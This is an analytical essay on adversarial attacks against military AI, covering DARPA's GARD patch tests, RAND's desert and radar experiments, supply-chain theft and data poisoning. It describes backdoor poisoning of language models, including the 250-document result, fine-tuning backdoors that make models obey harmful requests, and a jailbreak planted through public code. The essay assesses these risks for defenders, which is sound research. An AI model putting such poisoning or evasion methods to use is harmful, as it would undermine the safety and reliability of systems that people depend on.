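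The three detectors reported the intended object 24, 9 and 27 percent of the time when the team inserted the patches digitally, but only 11, 2 and 4 percent of the time in the photographs. These averages include patches computed for a different detector, but even the most successful set, tested against the detector it was made for, fell from 50 percent to 17 percent. It was easier to cause some error than a chosen one, as between 17 and 38 percent of the photographed patches led a detector to report an object of some kind.

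The same patches succeeded in only 15 percent of the photographs where the patch filled less than a tenth of the picture, but in all 11 where it filled more. In a picture taken from a drone, a patch on a vehicle would usually fill far less than a tenth of the image, though an attacker could compute the patch for that apparent size.

Liu and colleagues also tested their defense on 138 of these photographs, covering six patches, and reported that it cut the attack's success rate from 7.97 to 2.17 percent. That is a drop from 11 successes to 3, which suggests that the defense helps, but the numbers are too small to support much confidence.

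To imitate printed patches, Armory's developers photographed green screens in 15 scenes so that software could later insert a patch with realistic lighting and perspective. According to Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks made the detector report the chosen object 99 percent of the time, with or without JPEG compression. The MITRE team's printed patches succeeded far less often, but Armory's simulated attacker had access to the model and never had to print anything.

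### Siegelmann and Draper on the danger

In the announcement, Siegelmann said attack methods were "in their infancy" and warned of chaos in the near future, once they matured. She thought engineers had rushed ahead with machine learning and paid little attention to its weaknesses. She wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived".

The people working on GARD were more restrained in describing the threat. Intel (2020), which led one of the teams with Georgia Tech, described adversarial attacks as rare. About two years into the program, Federal News Network asked Draper whether anyone had carried out such attacks. Draper said that MITRE kept a public list of known cases, that there weren't many, and that most were "mischief". In ZDNet's *These experts are racing to protect AI from hackers*, he said that a criminal would find ordinary cyberattacks easier at the time, but that he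 expected attacks on AI to grow as the technology became more valuable.

Draper gave his most detailed account of the danger in *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast from the Open Source Initiative. His one real case was a company whose malware detector, he said, attackers had learned to fool in 2017. His biggest worry was a civilian scenario in which an enemy makes self-driving cars crash all over a city. He did not cite an attack on a military system in any of these interviews. Like Waltzman and Szayna, he pointed to the internet's late start on security, and he wanted defenses for AI in place before large attacks began. That is a reasonable case for a research program even if attacks are not yet common.

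Draper also promised less than Siegelmann had. He did not expect any defense to last forever, but he hoped for a community of developers who would share new defenses quickly. He said on the podcast that theory still lagged behind practice. Nobody could yet say how much security a defense gave a model, the way cryptographers can for a longer key. The program had about a year left and was still far from meeting its first objective.

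He did claim progress on physical attacks. He told Federal News Network that academic projects before GARD had mostly assumed an attacker who could alter the exact input, and that the program had extended the work to stickers and poisoning. The program's stated emphasis had changed little, since the 2019 solicitation already called physical attacks "of prime importance to real systems". Such attacks get past any defense that protects only the data inside a computer. The tests did change, however. Armory's first overhead scenario, from June 2020, used digital attacks meant to approximate physical ones. By July 2021 the testbed included the green-screen scenes and patches on satellite images, and simulated streets came later. The patches became more lifelike, but software still added them in all these tests.

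### The transfer to the Pentagon

Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, that a related program would deal more specifically with the military. GARD passed its work to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described the handover in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, a public interview at the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2024. He said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses and that DARPA had given the CDAO "some of those tools and capabilities", which it could adapt to military needs. He didn't name the tools or mention any system that used them.

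Turek also gave a military version of the familiar example, saying that a sticker might lead software to mistake a tank for a school bus. He noted that such attacks sometimes depend on knowledge of the algorithm. The Pentagon's budget documents went further, warning that deception could let adversaries "take control of autonomous systems", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The GARD tests described here measured wrong labels, missed objects and false detections, which do not show that an attacker could take control of a vehicle. Budget documents, like solicitations, exist to justify spending, though the sum here was small by military standards. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

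The CDAO therefore received tools that DARPA's teams had developed on public data but not yet adapted to military sensors and targets. A year later DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders for its next program, SABER, that assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems "does not exist".

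## Poisoning and theft judged as cybersecurity problems

The GARD tests usually gave the attacker a copy of the model and a way to alter its input. From 2020 on, several analysts in Washington asked how an enemy would get either one. They wrote more about stolen models, compromised suppliers and tampered data than about painted patterns, and treated the danger to military AI largely as a computer security problem.

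### An afternoon's work

*Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020) sorts attacks on machine learning into the categories that security specialists use for any computer system. Confidentiality attacks extract secrets, such as the model itself or facts about the people in its training data. Integrity attacks, which include evasion and poisoning, make the system give wrong answers. Availability attacks slow the system down or stop it. Andrew Lohn wrote the paper at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, for policymakers. He left out availability attacks because they had attracted the least attention. That is a gap in a paper about national security, since stopping the software may be all an enemy needs.

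To show how easy evasion could be, Lohn attacked a common image classifier using a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown landmark. The classifier labeled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, a fair guess for a model that had no label for universities. After Lohn made changes that a person would hardly notice, it labeled the picture a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Lohn made many versions of the attack in one afternoon. Each took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

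Those figures cover only the programming. Lohn had an exact copy of the model and fed the altered file straight into it, and he compared his position to that of an enemy who had recovered a crashed spy drone. Without the copy, he thought, the altered picture would still have a good chance of misleading other classifiers, but it would be harder to make them all answer "triceratops". An enemy hiding a truck may accept any wrong answer, but one who wants a bus to register as a rocket launcher needs a specific answer and therefore has to know more about the model. Military planners most need to know how hard it is to get an attack to its victim, which Lohn conceded varies from case to case.

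He did suggest that an attacker who can't get hold of a drone might guess what kind of model it uses and break into the company that designed it. The attacker might instead alter the public data that developers often start from, an idea that Puscas took up in the UNIDIR report.

Lohn's own example of poisoning involves software that decides each month's supply shipments from records of past demand. An adversary tampers with the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, the software sends Syria only half its usual oil for tanks the following month. The adversary can then cause a shortage by arranging for extra screws to go to Kazakhstan. The example is invented, but it supports Waltzman and Szayna's point that logistics is not a safe use of machine learning.

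Lohn didn't expect defenses inside the model to work for long. He argued that attackers could usually move faster than defenders and that finding a new attack cost less than retraining a model. He wanted designers to assume that some parts would fail and to build the rest of the system to compensate. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic. He was also wary of Comiter's idea that the United States should develop such attacks itself. He thought the country might do better to promote restraint, because it had the most to lose if AI proved vulnerable.

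### Shared data and software

In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) looked more closely at the data, models and code that developers share. Developers train on public collections such as ImageNet, which holds more than 14 million hand-labeled pictures. They download models that others have trained and adjust them for new tasks. They also rely on libraries, packages of ready-made code that thousands of strangers may have helped write. One library, TensorFlow, had about four million downloads in a month from a single distribution site.

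In Lohn's simplest example, a data collector working for a foreign intelligence agency relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. He thought this might be too easy to detect. He worried more about poisoned pretrained models, because a provider can publish a clean set of training data without disclosing that it used a different one.

His evidence that states would do this came from ordinary hacking. Intruders whom investigators linked to China had changed the code of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and customers around the world installed the altered product. One change, a secret password that looked like a programmer's debugging note, went unnoticed for two years. In 2016 an undergraduate infected 23 US government accounts and two military ones by giving malicious code a name similar to that of a popular software package.

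These cases show that people can slip bad code into trusted products. None involved a poisoned model, but people could plausibly slip in bad data too. Lohn admitted that it was hard to know exactly how serious the risk was. He counted 34 known security flaws in TensorFlow for 2020 and two for 2019, though the increase may mean that more people had started looking for them.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a later and better example. A researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, which the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, used for training. In 2025 the planted text let users get past the finished model's safety restrictions. This is good evidence that one person with no access to the company can poison a major model through the public web, but much weaker evidence that someone could poison a detector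 that engineers train on classified drone video.

### The commission and the two panels

The most official version of this warning appeared in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Waltzman and Szayna had written for the same commission. The chapter listed attacks on AI systems among five threats to the country and stated that "the threat is not hypothetical". It also cited a recent survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine learning.

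The commission's sources for this were a collection of case studies that MITRE maintained, a Microsoft blog post and an industry survey. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft co-wrote both the post and the survey. To its credit, the commission wrote that attacks were affecting commercial systems and did not claim a military case. But it then recommended that every government agency adopt a framework for assessing such attacks, and a reader could easily conclude that someone had attacked a weapon. The survey figure shows how few organizations had prepared, but not how many had been attacked or whether the unprepared ones had suffered as a result.

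The commission also wanted red teams to try to break government AI systems. Because so few people had the skills, it suggested that agencies share the teams.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop, held by CSET and Stanford University, on whether the usual methods of handling software flaws would work for AI. These methods include public lists of known flaws, severity scores, and procedures for telling a vendor about a flaw before making it public. Participants thought the methods were probably broad enough to cover AI and saw no need for a separate system.

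They expected some trouble in applying them. A model's flaws arise from the interaction of its data and training, so engineers may be unable to predict them before training. Repairing a flaw may require expensive retraining that makes the model worse at its normal work, and sometimes no repair is possible. Flaws can also vanish when engineers update a model, or exist in one locally adjusted copy and not in another. Puscas feared that an enemy who captured one drone could control the whole fleet, but an attack computed against one drone's model may fail on others if units have adjusted their copies differently.

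The participants also had difficulty defining an attack. Someone wearing sunglasses may confuse a face recognition system without meaning to, and so may a soldier covered in mud.

Musser and colleagues acknowledged that most attacks had taken place in research settings, and that much of the research assumed an attacker could alter individual pixels, which might be unrealistic. They still argued that the many flaws in ordinary software that are easier to exploit "should not distract" anyone from addressing AI vulnerabilities now, partly because organizations rarely share information about attacks. The problem would therefore probably go mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded.

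*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study on how the US Air Force should test AI, makes the strongest case for treating attacks on AI as a computer security problem. The study committee called strong cyber defense the first line of defense against "many (probably most)" such attacks. It thought that familiar threats, such as software flaws and disloyal employees, frequently outweighed the new ones. It also found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's deployed systems, given their existing protections.

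This finding depends on how well the protections work, and the committee acknowledged that Air Force testers cannot check for every possible breach. It also noted that an attacker may not need access to the target, because an attack built on a more accessible model may transfer to it.

The committee's main remedy was "zero trust", an approach in which a network keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program, including those already inside. The Pentagon was applying this only to its enterprise systems, and the committee wanted it for every Air Force system that uses AI. It thought zero trust could protect many or all of the points at which an enemy might attack a model. That seems too optimistic, because such checks can confirm that a picture came from the right camera and wasn't altered on the way, but they can't detect that an enemy repainted a truck to fool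 the model.

The committee also described an enemy who corrupts training data without breaching anything. He uses camouflage and concealment to control what the Air Force's sensors record, and engineers later train models on those recordings. Comiter had made the same point about enemy aircraft that change how they appear on radar. If engineers update a model with footage from the front, the enemy can shape part of its training data. Keeping the training data apart from the operational network reduces his influence, but the model then adapts more slowly to wartime conditions. Lohn had noticed a similar dilemma, in which freezing a model prevents further poisoning but gives people developing an evasion attack an unchanging target.

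These assessments are less independent than their number suggests. Lohn and Kumar both helped organize the workshop and write its report, along with staff from MITRE and the head of testing at the Pentagon's AI office. Lohn was also one of the RAND researchers who worked with Zhang. The assessments' agreement that AI security belongs with cybersecurity is informed, but it arises partly because the same few people worked on several of them.

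### A poisoned drone, from access to effect

Banerjee and Aarne give a hypothetical military example of a backdoor, in which a drone works normally until it sees a particular marking on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target. Many things would have to go right for such an attack to work.

The enemy has to get poisoned pictures into data that engineers will use for this drone. He can't reach classified footage unless he has recruited someone who handles it or broken into a contractor's network. Public data is easier to poison, but he can't control whether his pictures pass the developer's filters or end up in the training set. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

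The pictures then have to get past anyone who checks them. A second labeler who sees a rocket launcher marked as a farm truck will probably correct the label. Researchers have poisoned a model with normal-looking, correctly labeled pictures, so an enemy could avoid using wrong labels, but that method takes more skill.

Next, the model has to learn to connect the marking with the wrong answer. The enemy probably doesn't know the model's exact design or what else is in the training data. According to Lohn, attackers often need a lot of time to train their own model and confirm that the poison works. If the enemy trains that model on different footage, he may draw the wrong conclusion from the test.

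Acceptance testing may be the easiest stage for the attacker. The National Academies committee considered testing for every possible trigger intractable, and it noted that researchers had found ways to make triggers hard for people and machines to detect. Its fallback was a separate monitor that watches the model in use and reacts if performance drops. Such a monitor might detect a model that begins missing everything, but it would have more trouble with one that misses six marked trucks.

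After that, the backdoor has to last until the war. Engineers may retrain the model on clean data in the meantime, or replace it.

In wartime, the enemy's crews have to put the marking on the right vehicles, make it large enough for the drone's camera to pick up, and keep it clear of mud and netting. The secret is harder to keep because a number of soldiers have to know about the marking, or at least follow an odd order to paint it. The enemy also gains nothing from the drone's mistake if a radar or an analyst finds the truck anyway, and may not learn that the truck has been found until someone shoots at it.

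That makes seven conditions: access, checking, learning, testing, survival, display and effect. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance of going the enemy's way and none depends on the others. The chance of the whole plan working is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and these are only for illustration, but they show how a series of fairly likely steps can add up to an unlikely plan. They also show the value of an insider. Someone who works on the training data, knows how his colleagues check it and sees the test results might raise the chances for access, checking, learning and testing to 95 percent each. The chance of success would rise to about 28 percent. A government could also try several suppliers at once.

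Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the motive and a record of sabotaging important technology. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. They doubt that anyone would yet put substantial resources into merely degrading a model's performance, because AI is not central enough to weapons to justify the effort, but they expect that to change.

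### A fixed share or a fixed number

How much data the enemy has to corrupt makes a large difference to how much access he needs. Researchers used to state the requirement as a share of the training data, and one earlier experiment on language models used 0.1 percent. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a developer trains on 260 billion tokens and the average poisoned document has 1,680, then 0.1 percent comes to

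0.001 × 260,000,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

A model trained on 12 billion tokens would need only about 7,000. If this were the right way to count, large models would be safer, because the attacker's work would grow with the training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger phrase.

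The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

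The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. In these tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

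Souly and colleagues wrote that they had not demonstrated a complete attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complex ones may take more poisoned examples. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, though nothing in the results suggests that the pattern stops at that size.

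### What 250 documents mean for closed data

The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so their result doesn't show how an enemy would get anything into a closed military archive, which is the hardest part of the plan for anyone without an insider. The figure of 250 documents comes from tests on text, so it doesn't apply directly to drones either. Training a detector to ignore a marked rocket launcher from many angles might take more or fewer poisoned examples.

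The study weakens the argument that an archive is safe if no single contractor labels more than 1 percent of its pictures. In an archive of a million pictures, a contractor with a 1 percent share still handles 10,000. If a few hundred poisoned pictures are enough for an attack, neither the contractor's small share nor the size of the archive prevents it.

Closed archives have the advantage of often being small enough to inspect. If someone hid 250 poisoned pictures among 100,000 and an inspector examined 1,000 at random, she would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If the archive held 100 million pictures, her chance would be about a quarter of 1 percent. Both figures assume that she would recognize any poisoned picture she saw, which the better kinds of poisoning are designed to prevent.

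A military model may also be a public model with classified training added. JASON recommended building on public networks in 2017, and Lohn described how common the practice had become by 2021. An army could fully protect its own footage and still start from a model that someone had poisoned years earlier. Training on clean military data might remove the effects of the poisoning, as it partly did in the language-switching experiment, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it. The fine-tuning results are worrying for a different reason. Closed data is used at that stage, and a disloyal employee might need to poison only a small number of examples.

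### The intruder's other options

A good objection to much of this is that an enemy who has broken into a military network can do far worse than alter training pictures. He can erase the data, shut down the servers or read the war plans. Zhang and colleagues raised this point in their 2022 report, which does not assess attacks delivered by breaking into the network. They granted, however, that an intruder could also alter data subtly and stay hidden. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), conventional cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker already has access.

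The objection is hard to answer when an attacker already has access to a live video feed. He would have little reason to compute a faint pattern for each frame to fool the detector when he could freeze the picture, replace it with old footage or delete the detector's reports before an analyst sees them. These attacks are simpler and work regardless of which model the defender uses.

This argument is less convincing for training data, because the break-in and the damage may happen in different places. The contractor's office where people label pictures is probably easier to enter than the network that controls drones in a war. An enemy who wrecks the contractor's servers in peacetime causes a delay and alerts everyone. If he poisons the data instead, the army itself may carry the result onto a closed network he could never have reached. Destruction also brings a greater risk of retaliation,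 and Banerjee and Aarne note that the fear of getting caught restrains governments.

Past attacks lend some support to both sides. The intruders at Juniper could have done obvious damage but chose changes that stayed hidden for years. Russian hackers also went through a trusted supplier, the software company SolarWinds, to break into American agencies. But the changes at Juniper let the intruders read secret traffic, a benefit they could get and verify immediately, while a poisoned drone model would help an attacker only in a war that may never come. Lohn's list of supply-chain attacks also includes NotPetya, in which Russian attackers used their hidden access to a software supplier to spread destructive malware that did more costly damage than any earlier cyberattack.

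The objection is also weak against poisoning from outside, since a person who posts bad data on the public web or parks a disguised truck under a drone hasn't broken into anything and has no access to servers he could wreck. His difficulty, as Banerjee and Aarne described, is that he can't control what happens next.

Theft is the most believable of these attacks. Spies already copy files from defense contractors, and a trained model is a file. A thief who copies it can still do something more destructive later, and the theft doesn't depend on when the model is trained or on soldiers remembering to paint a marking. An enemy with a stolen model could test patterns on an exact copy as many times as he liked, as Lohn could when he altered an image of Healy Hall so that a model labeled it a triceratops. The enemy would still have to get his pattern in front of a camera.

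## RAND's 2022 tests of hiding targets from military AI

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried to fool a drone's camera in the California desert with a Jeep and large sheets of printed paper. They combined the results with tests on radar images and recorded speech in a study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They finished the research in August 2021, and RAND published it in December 2022 after a security review. Two other RAND authors had warned in 2019 that enemies could deceive the Pentagon's machine learning. Zhang's team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied.

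### The hunt for a valuable target

In the team's near-future scenario, the United States (Blue) is looking for a valuable piece of equipment belonging to an enemy (Red). Blue's aircraft carry ordinary cameras and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes gathered along the flight path and works at night and through vegetation. Blue also intercepts Red's voice messages. People can examine only a small part of this data, so AI searches each source, another program combines the findings, and analysts check what the software reports.

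Red can hide the equipment by causing false negatives, or create so many false positives that Blue's analysts can't keep up. The team studied only hiding, and assumed that Red has to change the object or the signal itself rather than break into Blue's network.

This arrangement helps an attacker who hides targets. Analysts check the software's reports, so they may recognize a decoy, but few people review footage in which the software found nothing. A successful patch could keep working until Blue found the vehicle some other way.

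### How much the attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues began by measuring how well secrecy protects a model. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, the public collection of tiny pictures, until it labeled 73 percent of test pictures correctly. Then they digitally altered pictures with the method from the earlier truck example, running the attack five times with different assumptions about what Red knew. Whenever Red lacked the exact model, they trained a substitute and used it to compute the changes.

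| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common kinds of object, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. An attacker who knew nothing about the model reduced its accuracy to little better than that. The team then blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, and the model's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent.

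Two defenses made Blue's models less accurate. Blue could split its training data, build several models and keep spares in case Red stole the one in use. With the data split three ways, each model was only 10 to 12 percent accurate under the no-knowledge attack, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Blue could also scramble the pixels of every picture in a secret way. That made Red's attacks much less effective, but it lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 20 percent.

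These results don't fit the report's main findings, which list "high knowledge requirements" as a reason such attacks are difficult. In this test, Red did only ten percentage points worse when it knew nothing about Blue's model. The team acknowledge in a note that revealing details gave Red only a minor advantage. They suggest that CIFAR-10's pictures are so alike that Red's substitute closely resembled Blue's model. An enemy who has never seen Blue's drone footage would probably do worse, and the team wanted the Pentagon to repeat the test on its own models. Their explanation is plausible, but the claim about knowledge then depends on their judgment that a good substitute for a military model would be hard to build.

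### A Jeep in the desert

For the camera test, a hired photographer flew a drone behind a Jeep Wrangler as it drove around a property in Kern County. The photographer shot 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet. The sun glared off the bodywork, and the Jeep kicked up dust and passed behind trees. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details.

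The team attacked three detectors it had trained, one on satellite pictures, one on aerial pictures, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. It computed each patch with full knowledge of the detector and first pasted the patches into pictures digitally. The larger patch cut the Humvee detector's mAP from 71 to 2, the aerial detector's from 45 to 0, and the satellite detector's from 5 to 2. The satellite detector barely worked even before the attack, whereas the winner of the public contest that supplied its training pictures had scored 28.

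Zhang and colleagues describe this as reducing detection rates to nearly zero, which is misleading for the Humvee detector. A detector's mAP drops both when it misses real objects and when it reports objects that aren't there. Hartnett and colleagues also published average recall, which measures only how well the detector finds real objects, and for the Humvee detector it fell only from 77 to 73. The detector still found the Humvee but also reported many others that weren't there. The aircraft detector did miss real cars, as its recall fell from 62 to 1. A patch of the same size that wasn't computed to fool the detector reduced recall to 38, partly by covering objects.

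The team then printed patches on sheets up to 4 feet square, fixing some to the Jeep and laying others on the ground along its route. The two publications describe the outcome differently. Hartnett and colleagues wrote that they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches distracted the detectors until the drone rose above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. Even in this more favorable account, the example from 100 feet shows the Jeep marked as two objects instead of one, so an analyst who received that report would still find it.

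When the team photographed the printed sheets close up with a phone, the detectors reported many false objects on them, so the printing hadn't caused the failure. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The team's best guess was that the patches stopped working when their size changed. In one digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent of its original size removed its effect completely.

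The experiment was not a very good test of hiding. The team used a method that pushes a detector toward errors of any kind, and the resulting patches mostly cause false detections. Hartnett and colleagues admit that it makes little sense to put such a patch on a vehicle you want to hide, since it replaces one detection with several, but they did so because it was convenient for filming. For all but one patch, they also skipped the turtle team's method of computing the pattern over many simulated views. The exception, computed over a range of sizes, did no better.

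Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success with a pattern computed specifically for hiding. They released their results, in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, in the month that RAND finished its research. They computed patches to lower a detector's confidence that any object was present, varying the size, rotation and brightness. They put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from a balcony 40 meters (about 130 feet) up and a drone at 60 meters (about 200 feet). The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its usual level, depending on the car and the light. If a car normally scores 0.9, a cut to a quarter leaves it at about 0.23, well below the researchers' detection threshold of 0.5.

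RAND's 100-foot limit therefore applies only to its own patches, detectors and camera. But Du and colleagues had the exact model and computed their patterns from photographs they had taken beforehand of the same street and car park. An army could rarely count on having either the model or such photographs. Woo and Lee's 2026 figures for printed patches are identical to those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers provide only one field test between them.

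A newer study's results are closer to RAND's view. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) limited their patterns to colors a particular printer could reproduce and a size that would fit on a flat part of a vehicle. They tested the decal in simulation on a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. The model lost the vehicle in 69 percent of cases from 19 to 30 meters up, but in only 4 percent from 50 to 63 meters. Against four ordinary detectors, the computed decals did at most 2.6 percentage points better than plain ones of the same size. The attack on the first model weakened as the camera moved away from directly overhead and never worked beyond 60 degrees. This supports another point made by Zhang and colleagues, that Red can't choose the angle from which Blue films.

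Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. In the 21 pairs of pictures that matched the simulated heights, the decal never worked. That sounds decisive, but an attack that succeeds 13.3 percent of the time would still fail 21 times in a row about once in 20 attempts:

(1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05

The simulation had predicted success in about 12 percent of cases, so the photographs can't show whether printing made the attack any weaker.

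### Patches the size of football fields

Zhang and colleagues estimated that Red would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields. The technical paper contains a calculation that helps explain this. Each pixel in the satellite pictures covers 30 centimeters of ground, and the smaller patch was 160 pixels wide. At full scale, its width would be

160 × 0.3 m = 48 m

and its area 2,304 square meters, a little under half an American football field. The larger patch, 320 pixels wide, would cover about 1.7 fields. The team's printed sheets were about 1.2 meters wide, or 40 times too narrow. To the satellite detector, a sheet that size is a square of about four pixels by four, which leaves little room for a pattern.

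A patch that large can protect only something that rarely moves, such as a building or a parked missile system, and Blue's analysts would easily spot it.

The football-field estimate depends on the resolution of Blue's images. If each pixel covered 5 centimeters, the same 160-pixel patch would be 8 meters wide, still too big for a Jeep but possible on a large trailer. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to distance, noting that a real surveillance aircraft might fly at 25,000 feet and film from as far as 250 kilometers away. Distance matters less if the aircraft has a longer lens. Any image detailed enough to distinguish a rocket launcher from a farm truck must have many pixels on the vehicle, and some of them will fall on the patch. The estimate is reasonable for satellite images like those in the test, but it shouldn't reassure anyone whose drones film in fine detail.

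The team's proposed defense exploits the patches' sensitivity to size. Blue would enlarge and shrink each picture and run detectors on all the versions, so Red's pattern would have to work at every size. This would probably have beaten the team's own patches, given the result at 89.5 percent. The team didn't test it against patches like those of Du and colleagues, which were designed to tolerate some variation in size.

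### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argued that even an excellent patch would fail to protect a moving vehicle. Suppose it fools the detector in 99 percent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of every 100, and the average time between detections is

1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

A truck moving at 40 miles an hour covers about 200 feet in that time. The team thought a clever program could join such sightings into an accurate track.

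The calculation's main assumption, given in a note, is that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. That is unlikely for video, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same truck from nearly the same angle in the same light. A patch that works in one will usually work in the next. In the test by Du and colleagues, how well the attack worked depended on which car they used and whether it stood in sun or shade, and neither changes from frame to frame. Shrestha and colleagues found that a single pose of one toy vehicle accounted for most of the small average effect in their photographs.

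Suppose instead that the patch works or fails for a whole second at a time, still with 99 percent success. Blue now gets one fresh chance per second instead of 30, and the average wait for a detection is about 100 seconds. The truck can travel more than a mile in that time. The difference is even clearer for a truck that has to cross open ground for one minute:

- with independent frames, its chance of crossing unseen is 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 70 million
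- with one-second runs, its chance is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent

Longer runs would help Red more. If the patch worked or failed for an entire flight, 99 flights in 100 would see nothing.

Correlated errors help Blue in one way, because a detection lasting a full second is easy to believe. A detection in a single frame looks like a glitch, and many programs would discard it. If Blue's software required three detections in a row, independent errors would keep the truck hidden for about nine hours on average, while one-second runs of detections would still reveal it about every 100 seconds. The 3.3-second figure therefore holds only if errors are independent and the software keeps isolated detections.

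The patches that the team printed came nowhere near 99 percent, so they would still fail. But Blue can't rely on the frame rate alone to defeat a better patch.

### Reflectors on radar

Computed patterns are harder to use against radar, because paint that changes a vehicle's color does not necessarily change its radar echo. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had fooled neural networks that analyze radar images, but only by altering the images digitally. Zhang's team wanted a method Red could physically carry out and chose corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse back to its source. A reflector one foot wide can appear as a bright spot large enough to cover nearby objects.

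The team trained a detector on public radar images of ten types of military vehicle, already pasted into larger radar scenes. They then added a reflector's simulated echo to the images, without testing a physical reflector. The detector scored a mAP of 57 on the original scenes and 32 with a reflector at the center of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. When the team searched for the most harmful positions for three reflectors, the best arrangement they found was a cluster near a single vehicle.

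After the team retrained the detector on scenes with reflectors, its mAP recovered to 56. The team concluded that reflectors were a poor choice for Red because they are easy to train against and conspicuous, and Blue might respond by sending a camera to look.

The recovery is encouraging, but the detector was retrained on only one kind of reflector, always at the center of the vehicle. The team did not test larger reflectors but expected that big enough ones could hide a scene completely, though not on the move. The simulation also left out the clutter and changing angles of a real flight.

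A more capable enemy might transmit false signals to the radar. The team left this to specialists and argued that it wasn't really an attack on AI, since a good false signal would deceive a human analyst too. That is a sensible way to decide whether AI adds a new weakness to radar, but the distinction matters less to a commander whose radar falsely shows an empty field.

### Altered voices

In the third set of tests, Red changes a voice message before transmitting it, so that Red's people can understand it but Blue's software can't. Blue wants to know who spoke and what they said.

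The team used a well-known method from 2018, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds faint, carefully computed noise to a recording. They recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered it so that a transcription program transcribed it as "continue forward". The altered recording sounded the same to a listener. With full knowledge of the program, they could make the attack succeed every time, and it took about a minute of computing for each second of speech.

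They then compared it with three crude tricks. For this they used a program that identifies speakers and Mandarin recordings of 100 people.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering a digital recording's sampling rate (the number of measurements per second) by only 10 percent seriously reduced the program's accuracy, though a listener would not notice the change. Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed attacks were less effective than traditional tricks, even in a best case for the attacker.

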